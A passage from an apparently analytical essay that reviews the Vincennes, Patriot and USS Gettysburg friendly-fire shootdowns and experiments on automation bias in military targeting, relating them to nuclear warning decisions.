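The crew had good reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle with the US Navy in April. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, USS Stark. Over the previous month, US ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. Based on those challenges, a sailor would have expected an unknown aircraft from Iran to be military, although more than 1,000 airline flights crossed the Gulf each week.

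The radar detected Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, and an operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes later, the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 because of a mistake with a separate IFF receiver. The receiver picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to change by hand as an aircraft moved. He had selected Flight 655 as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the receiver was still set to the area around Bandar Abbas. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, and Fogarty concluded that the receiver could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The receiver displayed Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

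That reading appeared only briefly. Aegis matched IFF replies to individual tracks, and for Flight 655 it recorded no Mode II reply. It did record Mode III code 6760, the code the control tower had told the pilot to use. Another operator checked the aircraft's IFF again after hearing the announcement and got only Mode III. These results should have weakened the case for an F-14, but they could not rule one out because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent Mode III codes too.

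Other checks also failed. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor look for the flight in the airline schedule, but he did not find it. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and told Captain Rogers that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. By then an operator had labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen, where everyone in command could see it.

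Rogers asked the admiral commanding the task force to agree to engage the aircraft. The admiral, who had no usable live data link and knew only what the ship told him, agreed but told Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. Vincennes broadcast warnings on the military and international distress frequencies. The pilot was probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to monitor the international channel, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Rogers counted the lack of an answer among his reasons for firing, but an airliner whose crew had not heard the warnings would not have answered either.

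Rogers had intended to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft to support the claim that it was an F-14. As the aircraft came within about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer passing updates over the internal voice circuit, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers turned the key, and two missiles hit the Airbus eight miles from the ship.

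Crist put the time from first detection to the decision to fire at seven minutes and five seconds. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had known about the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. Rogers had spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. He made his decision only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

### The descent that never happened

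Flight 655 climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it. Spoken warnings from Vincennes gave its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet. After the shootdown, several members of the ship's crew remembered the aircraft descending.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data (feet) | Altitude one of the crew recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
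| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

Some of the crew correctly remembered the altitude for at least part of the flight. But taken together, the recollections in the table describe an aircraft diving towards the ship.

Faulty memory probably explains some of this. Fogarty noticed that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. At least one operator seems to have read the figure then and later remembered reading it before the launch. Misremembering cannot explain the petty officer's reports, though, because he started making them before Rogers fired.

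A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was sure an F-14 was attacking and, under stress, his mind changed the data to fit. Fogarty thought it was also possible that the petty officer had confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Flight 655 was briefly track 4474 before it became track 4131. About two minutes before the launch, a fire-control operator called up 4474 again and for five seconds had the readings of another aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported that Flight 655 had been flying at 445 knots, although its true speed was about 385. The similarity between the two higher speeds may be a coincidence, and Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft had shared the number 4131.

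Whatever its cause, the mistake would have been easy to catch, because the officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on a console in front of him. He passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the console. He testified that the reports came from people he knew to be reliable, and that he "had no reason to doubt them". Three others on watch supported the petty officer's belief, but Crowe pointed out that they might not have reached it independently. If they believed it only because they had heard him on the voice circuit, their agreement added no evidence.

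Rogers was following the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude in real time. For operations in the Gulf, he had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, where the officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. The coordinator's post, which normally provided a second check, went to someone inexperienced.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Aegis correctly recorded Flight 655 as a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, which was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that it was one. The crew assigned both labels, "unknown, assumed enemy" and "F-14", and could have used the Aegis measurements to question what they believed. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation does not support the common account that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew overruled it.

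The three senior officers disagreed about whether this would have saved the aircraft. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if the computer data had been his only source. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that any of the errors had been decisive. He argued that an F-14 at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", which Rogers would have had to treat the same way.

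Crowe is probably right that removing the label would not have been enough, but he is less convincing about the altitude. Rogers had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, yet he had already held his fire at 20 miles because one piece of evidence was missing, so he was still weighing the evidence. A report that the aircraft was climbing past 12,000 feet might have made him wait again. But he was running out of distance, and by Crowe's account he was entitled to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". Fogarty regarded visual identification as the only positive way to tell an airliner from an attacker, and no American fighter was close enough to attempt it. If a commander will hold fire only on proof that an aircraft is harmless, and nobody can get that proof in time, most checks cannot change the decision.

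The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew recognised it as a flight that sailors knew for carrying pilgrims, and an observer remembered people shouting that it was an airliner. The two thought they had told an officer, but that officer did not recall hearing them. The captain of Sides did not know it was an airliner, but he judged it harmless for reasons including its course, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He then turned his attention elsewhere. His judgement was also easier to make because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

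### A Tornado with a silent transponder

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it started to descend, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading directly for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

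The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The inquiry board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the known threat from Iraqi weapons.

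The Tornado should have answered the IFF signal, but its transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted code, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any signal during the flight. The battery could not try Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But the codes might not have helped, because a transponder without power cannot answer in any mode.

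The crew may also have given the missing reply too much weight. The Patriot computer used it as one of the features for classifying an object as hostile, so if the crew took the silence as confirmation of the label, they were counting the same evidence twice. Independent evidence would have had to come from another radar, for example, or from a headquarters that knew which aircraft were returning, and the battery had little access to either. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it reached its battalion headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board thought that a wider view of the air operation would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

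The board concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would have been a kind of check. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The crew followed the rules of engagement, which the board criticised, and it is hard to blame them for not waiting when the supposed missile was heading for them.

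### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units switched their launchers to standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Its missile destroyed an F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

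The standby rule gave people time for a second look but did not ensure that they took one or had anything new to look at. It also gave an ordinary preparatory order the effect of an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado meant to shoot at what they thought was a missile, but in the F/A-18 case nobody in the battalion had decided to shoot at anything when the launcher fired. If the two cases had involved a nuclear-armed rival, the F/A-18 launch would have been closer to accidental escalation, and the Tornado launch to a deliberate order based on a false belief.

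An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair. He thought that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the Army learned about trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded at the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's investigation. Writing in his own name in 2017, he said the Army had trusted Patriot "in a naïve manner", had not prepared its crews to supervise automation, and had not accepted that supervising an automated system is a different job from operating one by hand. He had an interest in this conclusion because he had warned the Army in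 1992. But a separate panel of Pentagon advisers, the Defense Science Board (2005), reached much the same view. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The board explained that this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles over 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the system could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate was likely to produce a false target eventually. Patriot classified nearly all of those aircraft without incident, but two of the 11 engagements Hawley counts in the war hit friendly aircraft. Operators who judged Patriot by its everyday performance would have thought it extremely reliable, but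 its instructions to fire were wrong much more often than that performance suggested.

Crews who trusted Patriot less might have spared the Tornado, but they might also have let a real missile through. All nine ballistic missiles were threatening areas that Patriot was defending. The board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

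On Vincennes the same advice could have made things worse. Less trust in the identification supervisor's IFF box would have helped, because the false F-14 identification came from it, but less trust in the Aegis altitude would not. The adviser never looked at the altitude, and the petty officer apparently looked and misread it. They trusted what a colleague told them, or their own expectations, more than they should have. The problem wasn't really algorithm aversion, as nothing in Fogarty's findings suggests that anyone read the correct altitude and rejected it because they thought the computer was wrong. Laboratory experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice from a machine, but investigators of a single shootdown often have to separate several kinds of trust.

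Better advice would have been more specific. The identification supervisor needed to know that his box did not follow the aircraft automatically, and the air-threat adviser needed to glance at his console when a report changed the picture just before firing. Both could have checked in seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable check available. Just being more sceptical would still have left them with a silent object and about a minute to decide.

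For this reason, most of the proposed fixes dealt with equipment and procedures. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider displaying altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF box follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screen to show whether a contact was ascending or descending. After the Tornado's loss, the commander of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a test with a control authority after each take-off. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, better links between air-defence systems, and more operator control over Patriot. It was "puzzled" that earlier training exercises had exposed Mode 4's poor performance without prompting a robust fix.

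### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

These problems outlasted the equipment of 1988 and 2003. Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, an Aegis ship of the same class as Vincennes, shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the F/A-18s were returning from a strike on Houthi targets in Yemen when the cruiser mistook one for an incoming missile and fired two missiles.

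The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident, but commanders realised what was happening too late to use it. In its summary, published by SeaWaves, the Navy also blamed a lack of integrated training opportunities.

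Gettysburg was an Aegis cruiser, like Vincennes, but its mistake resembled the one over Kuwait, where a friendly aircraft on its way home was taken for a missile. The kind of mistake therefore does not seem to depend on which system is used. Training together helps because a crew that has often tracked the carrier's own aircraft coming back from missions has a better idea of what a normal return looks like, and more reason to hesitate before treating one as an attack.

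### What carries over to a nuclear crisis

Warning officers and air-defence crews face similar time limits. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and Rogers had less than half a minute to deal with the report of a descent. The officers who handled the alarms of 1980 and 1983 also had to react within minutes. In that time, people can use the information in front of them but can rarely find more.

The most worrying similarity is probably the influence of expectation. Relatively calm relations with Moscow helped American officers to doubt the alarm of November 1979. The Vincennes crew had warnings of an attack, a battle in progress and fighters at the airport, and several of them mistook an ordinary take-off for an attack run. This supports Scott Sagan's argument that the Cold War alarms could have turned out worse during serious tension. A single case cannot show how often people would make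 the same mistake, but it shows that trained people can misread a correct display when they are certain of what is coming.

The case also casts doubt on whether approval from higher up is a safeguard in itself. The admiral above Rogers agreed to the engagement within about a minute, based on the ship's own false report. In June 1980, by contrast, the command posts received data directly from some of the sensors and could compare it with NORAD's messages. Each extra level of command adds time and another person who may object, but it adds evidence only if it has its own source of information.

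The biggest difference between these cases and nuclear warning is authority. A Patriot crew could fire in self-defence, and Rogers needed only one superior's agreement, which came by radio. The officers who assess missile warnings cannot launch nuclear weapons, and their reports have to pass through several more people before anyone orders a launch. The reasons for haste also differ. Rogers thought he might lose his ship if he waited, and the Patriot crew thought they might lose their lives. A national leader is in a similar position only if waiting might leave the country unable to retaliate.

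Even without authority over nuclear weapons, air-defence crews can start a crisis between nuclear-armed states by shooting down the other side's aircraft. Iran had no nuclear weapons in 1988, but the Soviet Union had thousands when it shot down the Korean airliner three weeks before Petrov's alarm.

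## Experiments on whether people accept wrong advice about targets

In an experiment, researchers can record each participant's decision with and without advice by asking for an answer, giving advice, and asking again. They set the test, so they know the right answer and can deliberately give wrong advice. After an air-defence crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, by contrast, investigators can establish what the crew decided, but they have to guess what it would have decided without the machine.

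Experiments need to record each person's answer before showing them the AI's advice. If an operator sees software wrongly label an aircraft hostile before giving any answer, and then labels it hostile too, researchers can't tell whether the software misled the operator or the operator would have made the same mistake alone. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes, in its definition of reliance, that researchers know what each person predicted before seeing the AI's recommendation.

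### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In a 2022 survey reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's. About 1,000 people took part from each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Participants learned to look at three features of an aircraft: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit, and found out after each one whether they had been right. In the ten test trials that followed, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In the first five, they could see enough to work out the right answer. In the last five, they could not see one of the three features at all, so they sometimes had no way of knowing the answer.

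After giving a first answer, the participant usually received an identification from a supposed team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". This adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. The participant could then keep the first answer or switch. In about one trial in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood.

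Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the trials in which they received advice. They did so more often when the trial was hard and when the adviser was described as extensively tested. A tested human analyst was the most persuasive adviser. But among advisers still in testing, the AI persuaded more people than the human did. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a partly trained person.

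Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how knowledge of AI affects switching. They combined quiz answers, familiarity with the subject and practical experience into an index from 0 to 1. When the advice came from an AI, people at the bottom of the index had a 20 per cent probability of switching. This rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the index and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Familiarity alone produced the largest rise, from 19 per cent to 29, before a fall to 22. Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They suggest that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails.

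The curve is clearer than the reason for it. About half of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake, and the fall among the most knowledgeable participants could mean that they ignored good and bad advice alike. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence against that. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as knowledge of AI increased. But the evidence about the most knowledgeable participants comes from relatively few people. Three-quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on the index, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly.

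The aircraft task was also harder than it sounds. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the advice of an extensively tested system, and participants had not been told that the advice was random. Switching to the system's answer can be sensible under those conditions, even when that answer is wrong.

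### Scoring a single answer

Switching rates count good and bad decisions together. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and sorted the answers into four categories.

Suppose the aircraft on the screen belongs to the enemy. A cadet compares it with the guide and correctly answers "enemy", but the AI's advice is "friendly". Switching to "friendly" counts as automation bias, and keeping "enemy" counts as a correct rejection. Another cadet misreads the tail and answers "friendly", but the AI's advice is "enemy". Switching to "enemy" counts as correct use of the advice, and keeping "friendly" counts as algorithm aversion.

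| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy (right) | Friendly (wrong) | Friendly | Automation bias |
| Enemy (right) | Friendly (wrong) | Enemy | Correct rejection |
| Friendly (wrong) | Enemy (right) | Enemy | Correct use |
| Friendly (wrong) | Enemy (right) | Friendly | Algorithm aversion |

The table leaves out trials in which the AI's advice matches the cadet's first answer. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to match it, so a cadet who answers "enemy", receives the correct advice "enemy" and keeps that answer has not "followed" the advice. Researchers have to remove these trials before counting results, or they could classify the cadet's agreement as algorithm aversion.

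### West Point cadets and the public

The cadets' course director invited 529 of them by email, and 236 took the test in May 2025. They earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched less often than this group after every kind of advice.

| Adviser | Cadets who switched (%) | Public who switched (%) |
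|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| Human analyst | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Extensively tested | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Still in testing | 4.6 | 11.4 |

The first two rows compare AI with human advisers, and the last two divide the same advisers by how much testing they had supposedly undergone. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets, but they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Neither the type of adviser nor the amount of testing had much effect on the public.

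The overall rates in the text, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, are roughly half the averages in the paper's summary tables, which are 14 and 23 per cent. The paper does not explain the difference. Including the trials without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower the table averages only to about 12 and 20 per cent, so the rates in the text must cover a smaller set of trials or count only some of the switches. Cadets switched less than the public on either set of figures, but it is unclear how often either group changed its mind.

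Kahn and colleagues measured mistakes using only the AI advice in the five easier trials, where participants could have worked out the answer. They found that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9 per cent (20 of 516). Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, the public in 45.1 per cent of trials (718) and the cadets in 44.4 per cent (229). Kahn and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever made the cadets less likely to accept bad advice did not make them more likely to accept good advice.

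The percentages for wrong advice are too low, because the totals of 1,592 and 516 appear to include every easier trial with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. A statistical model in the paper, limited to trials with wrong advice, gives better estimates of 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets. These still understate how easily the AI misled people, since participants who had already chosen the wrong answer had no right answer to abandon. During practice, the public identified 52 per cent of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77 per cent. If they did equally well in the easier trials, wrong advice led the public to abandon about one in three of their right answers, and the cadets about one in nine.

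The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Of the cadets' 516 trials, about 258 should have had correct advice, and the paper classes 229 of those as aversion. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets would have had to start with the wrong answer in almost nine out of ten of these trials, which is hard to believe when they got 77 per cent right during practice. Much more likely, the count includes many trials in which cadets started with the right answer, received matching advice and kept their answer. The paper describes counting only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the published numbers do not fit that description. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that cadets accepted wrong advice less often than the public did, but very little evidence about how often anyone rejected correct advice.

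The paper's historical example of aversion is also doubtful, because it repeats the mistaken claim that Aegis identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner and the crew of USS Vincennes overruled the system.

### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its students about military technology and AI. The cadets scored 0.41 on the AI index, against 0.25 for the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree.

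But the statistical model gave no evidence that knowledge of AI was what protected the cadets. Once the model accounted for whether someone was a cadet, neither their AI background nor their trust in AI helped to predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may have mattered more. West Point is selective, and its students expect to make decisions like these in their careers. They were also much better at recognising aircraft, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement.

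Practice scores showed no effect in the model either, but this doesn't rule out skill as an explanation. People who are bad at the task have fewer right answers to abandon, but they may abandon them more readily. These tendencies could cancel out in a model that pools all trials with wrong advice.

Another difficulty is that the public answered in 2022, when few people had used a capable chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on technological knowledge, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is fair for the first answer, but the second answer depends on how much people trust an AI, and three years of using chatbots could have changed that in either direction. The public sample also came from nine countries. A cleaner test would take one group of cadets and give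 a randomly chosen half the training before testing everyone.

Horowitz and Kahn originally defended studying the general public by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. The West Point results suggest that they do, though it is still uncertain why.

### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for about two-thirds of a second. Each photograph was marked with a tick for enemy fighters or a tilde for civilians. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. They could not go back and check.

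A robot then agreed with the participant in half of the 12 trials and disagreed in the other half, whether or not the participant was right. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot's introduction included a warning that the robot could make mistakes and that the participant would make the final decision.

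The first experiment used 135 students, who worked with either a life-sized robot or a projection of one. The second used 423 Americans online.

| Result (%) | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1 | 65.0 |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8 | 41.3 |

Because there were only two possible answers, when the robot disagreed with someone who was right 72 per cent of the time, it was wrong about 72 per cent of the time. In these cases, a student who never changed their answer would have stayed at around 72 per cent accuracy, and one who always changed it would have dropped to around 28 per cent. The students' final accuracy was between these two figures, while the online participants' was below 50 per cent, worse than chance. Over all trials, the loss of accuracy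 was only about half as large, because people almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed with them.

The decisions to fire followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, the students went against their own first identification in 61.9 per cent of cases, and the online participants did so in 66.7 per cent.

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. Participants had some excuse. Nobody told them whether they had been right, so they could not learn that the robot's advice was useless, and a machine that claims to process images might well remember a symbol better than a person does. Before the robot spoke, the students who gave in rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who held firm. They went wrong partly because they underestimated their own memories. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's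 ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

The robot's human qualities made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the talking humanoid robot and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. The small difference makes the result more relevant to military software, which generally has no humanlike features.

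Participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to mislead when bad advice would have them do harm. This is mildly reassuring, since a false missile warning is advice of that kind.

The people in this experiment gave in far more often than the West Point cadets did. One likely reason is that Holbrook's participants could not check the advice because they had only a fading memory to rely on, whereas the cadets could compare visible features with a guide in the easier trials. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the robot also repeated its disagreement before people decided whether to fire. Horowitz and Kahn offer a closer comparison because their experiment included both easier and harder trials. People switched only about three percentage points more often in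 the harder ones.

### A copy of a real targeting tool

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes a more realistic study than those that used aircraft silhouettes or ticks and tildes. Bruce Schneier, a computer-security specialist, quotes its abstract in *AI for Military Support* (August 2026). The researchers built a close copy of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage.

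Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations. He objects to legal and ethical writers who assume, often without experimental evidence, that people will rubber-stamp whatever an AI recommends.

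This is a useful correction, and it comes from people with military experience using a realistic tool. But preferring human sources is different from catching a machine's mistakes. If personnel approved 90 per cent of the strikes that officers recommend and 80 per cent of those that software recommends, they would be showing some aversion to the software but could still be approving most of its wrong targets. To find out, researchers would have to include targets they know to be wrong and measure how often people approve them.

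The abstract reports that "explainable AI" features, which show users partly how a system reached its recommendation, led to more thoughtful evaluation and less aversion. That is good if the recommendation is right. But an explanation that uses the same faulty data as the recommendation may make a wrong target more convincing without giving anyone an independent way to test it.

The source of the advice mattered to the Israeli participants, but the West Point cadets treated machines and human analysts almost alike. The stakes may explain this difference, since the cadets were labelling aircraft while the Israeli participants were considering strikes that might kill civilians. The Israeli participants' distrust of the system grew with the expected harm.

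### After three months with a robot

Most experiments last a few minutes, while military staff may use the same system for years. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. It helped them gather intelligence, analyse threats and validate targets.

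At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which millions would die, and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser then recommended the choice with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. The adviser next recommended protecting civilians at the cost of more deaths overall. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

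The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so these changes were not errors and the experiment does not measure automation bias. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Still, a robot that cadets had known for three months influenced them about as much as a human colleague did. It is a little worrying that so many followed two opposite recommendations in a row.

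A study published by the Australian Army Research Centre recorded how participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. Its findings suggested that some people may ignore an AI tool's data entirely, although most researchers in the field assume that people always give it some weight. Ignoring a tool is a separate problem from distrusting it, because someone who never considered the advice has not judged it. The pilot study recommended tighter control of other factors that might have affected the results, and the Centre described a follow-up that used a more controlled choice experiment.

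### More accurate aids can make people check less

An older finding about reliability complicates the hope that training reduces automation bias. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users have a reason to keep checking software that fails every few days, but if it is right for months, checking seems like wasted effort and they gradually stop. Patriot crews in 2003 were supervising a system that had classified nearly all the aircraft around it without incident.

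A more accurate aid can lead to fewer wrong decisions even if its operator catches a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose one system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 reports and its operator misses eight, while another makes 100 and its operator misses 40. The first system causes far fewer wrong decisions, but its operator catches only a fifth of its mistakes, compared with three-fifths for the other operator. That weaker human check matters a great deal if one of the rare mistakes could be catastrophic.

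The aircraft and drone experiments could not reproduce this effect. The advice was wrong about half the time, participants saw only ten or twelve trials, and nobody told them during the test how accurate the advice had been, so they had no chance to build up trust from experience. An experiment to test the effect would need to give people a very accurate aid for weeks and then make it fail without warning.

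The closest result is the West Point cadets' response to descriptions of testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a good sign, because a sensible user should trust a well-tested system more than an unfinished one. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, yet the cadets switched nearly twice as often on its advice. Training people to look for evidence of testing is probably right in general, but it leaves them exposed to bad advice if the testing did not cover their situation, and warning systems cannot be tested on real nuclear attacks.

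In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air-defence systems. They warn that automation bias can lead even "otherwise knowledgeable users" to make obvious errors, and they recommend changes to design and procedures as well as training.

### From aircraft to missile warnings

None of these researchers tested a nuclear warning crew. The closest participants were Israeli personnel judging conventional strikes and American cadets in their late teens and early twenties. A commander with 20 years' service may have better judgement than a cadet, or may trust the system more because it has usually been right. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing mid-career and senior officers next.

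The participants faced no real danger and earned only course credit or a few dollars. Real danger could make people more careful. The Israeli results are weak evidence for this, since participants distrusted the system more when the imagined harm was greater. Danger could also make people act sooner; the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them.

Warning officers also see a different mix of true and false reports. In the aircraft experiment, right and wrong advice were about equally common. No officer has ever seen a real nuclear missile attack, so every report of one has been false. That experience should make officers more willing to doubt a false alarm, but it could lead them to dismiss a real attack. The aircraft experiment provides little evidence about that second danger and none about attacks that the machine fails to report. Participants could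 not revise their answers when they received no advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission.

The experiments also let people act on their own judgement, which military organisations often do not allow. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures instruct staff to trust an AI more than is warranted, the fault lies with the organisation, and a test of individuals will not detect it. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command in June 1980 might have recognised every false warning in a laboratory, but his orders would still have required him to alert the bombers.

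## The Minab school strike of February 2026 and the Maven targeting system

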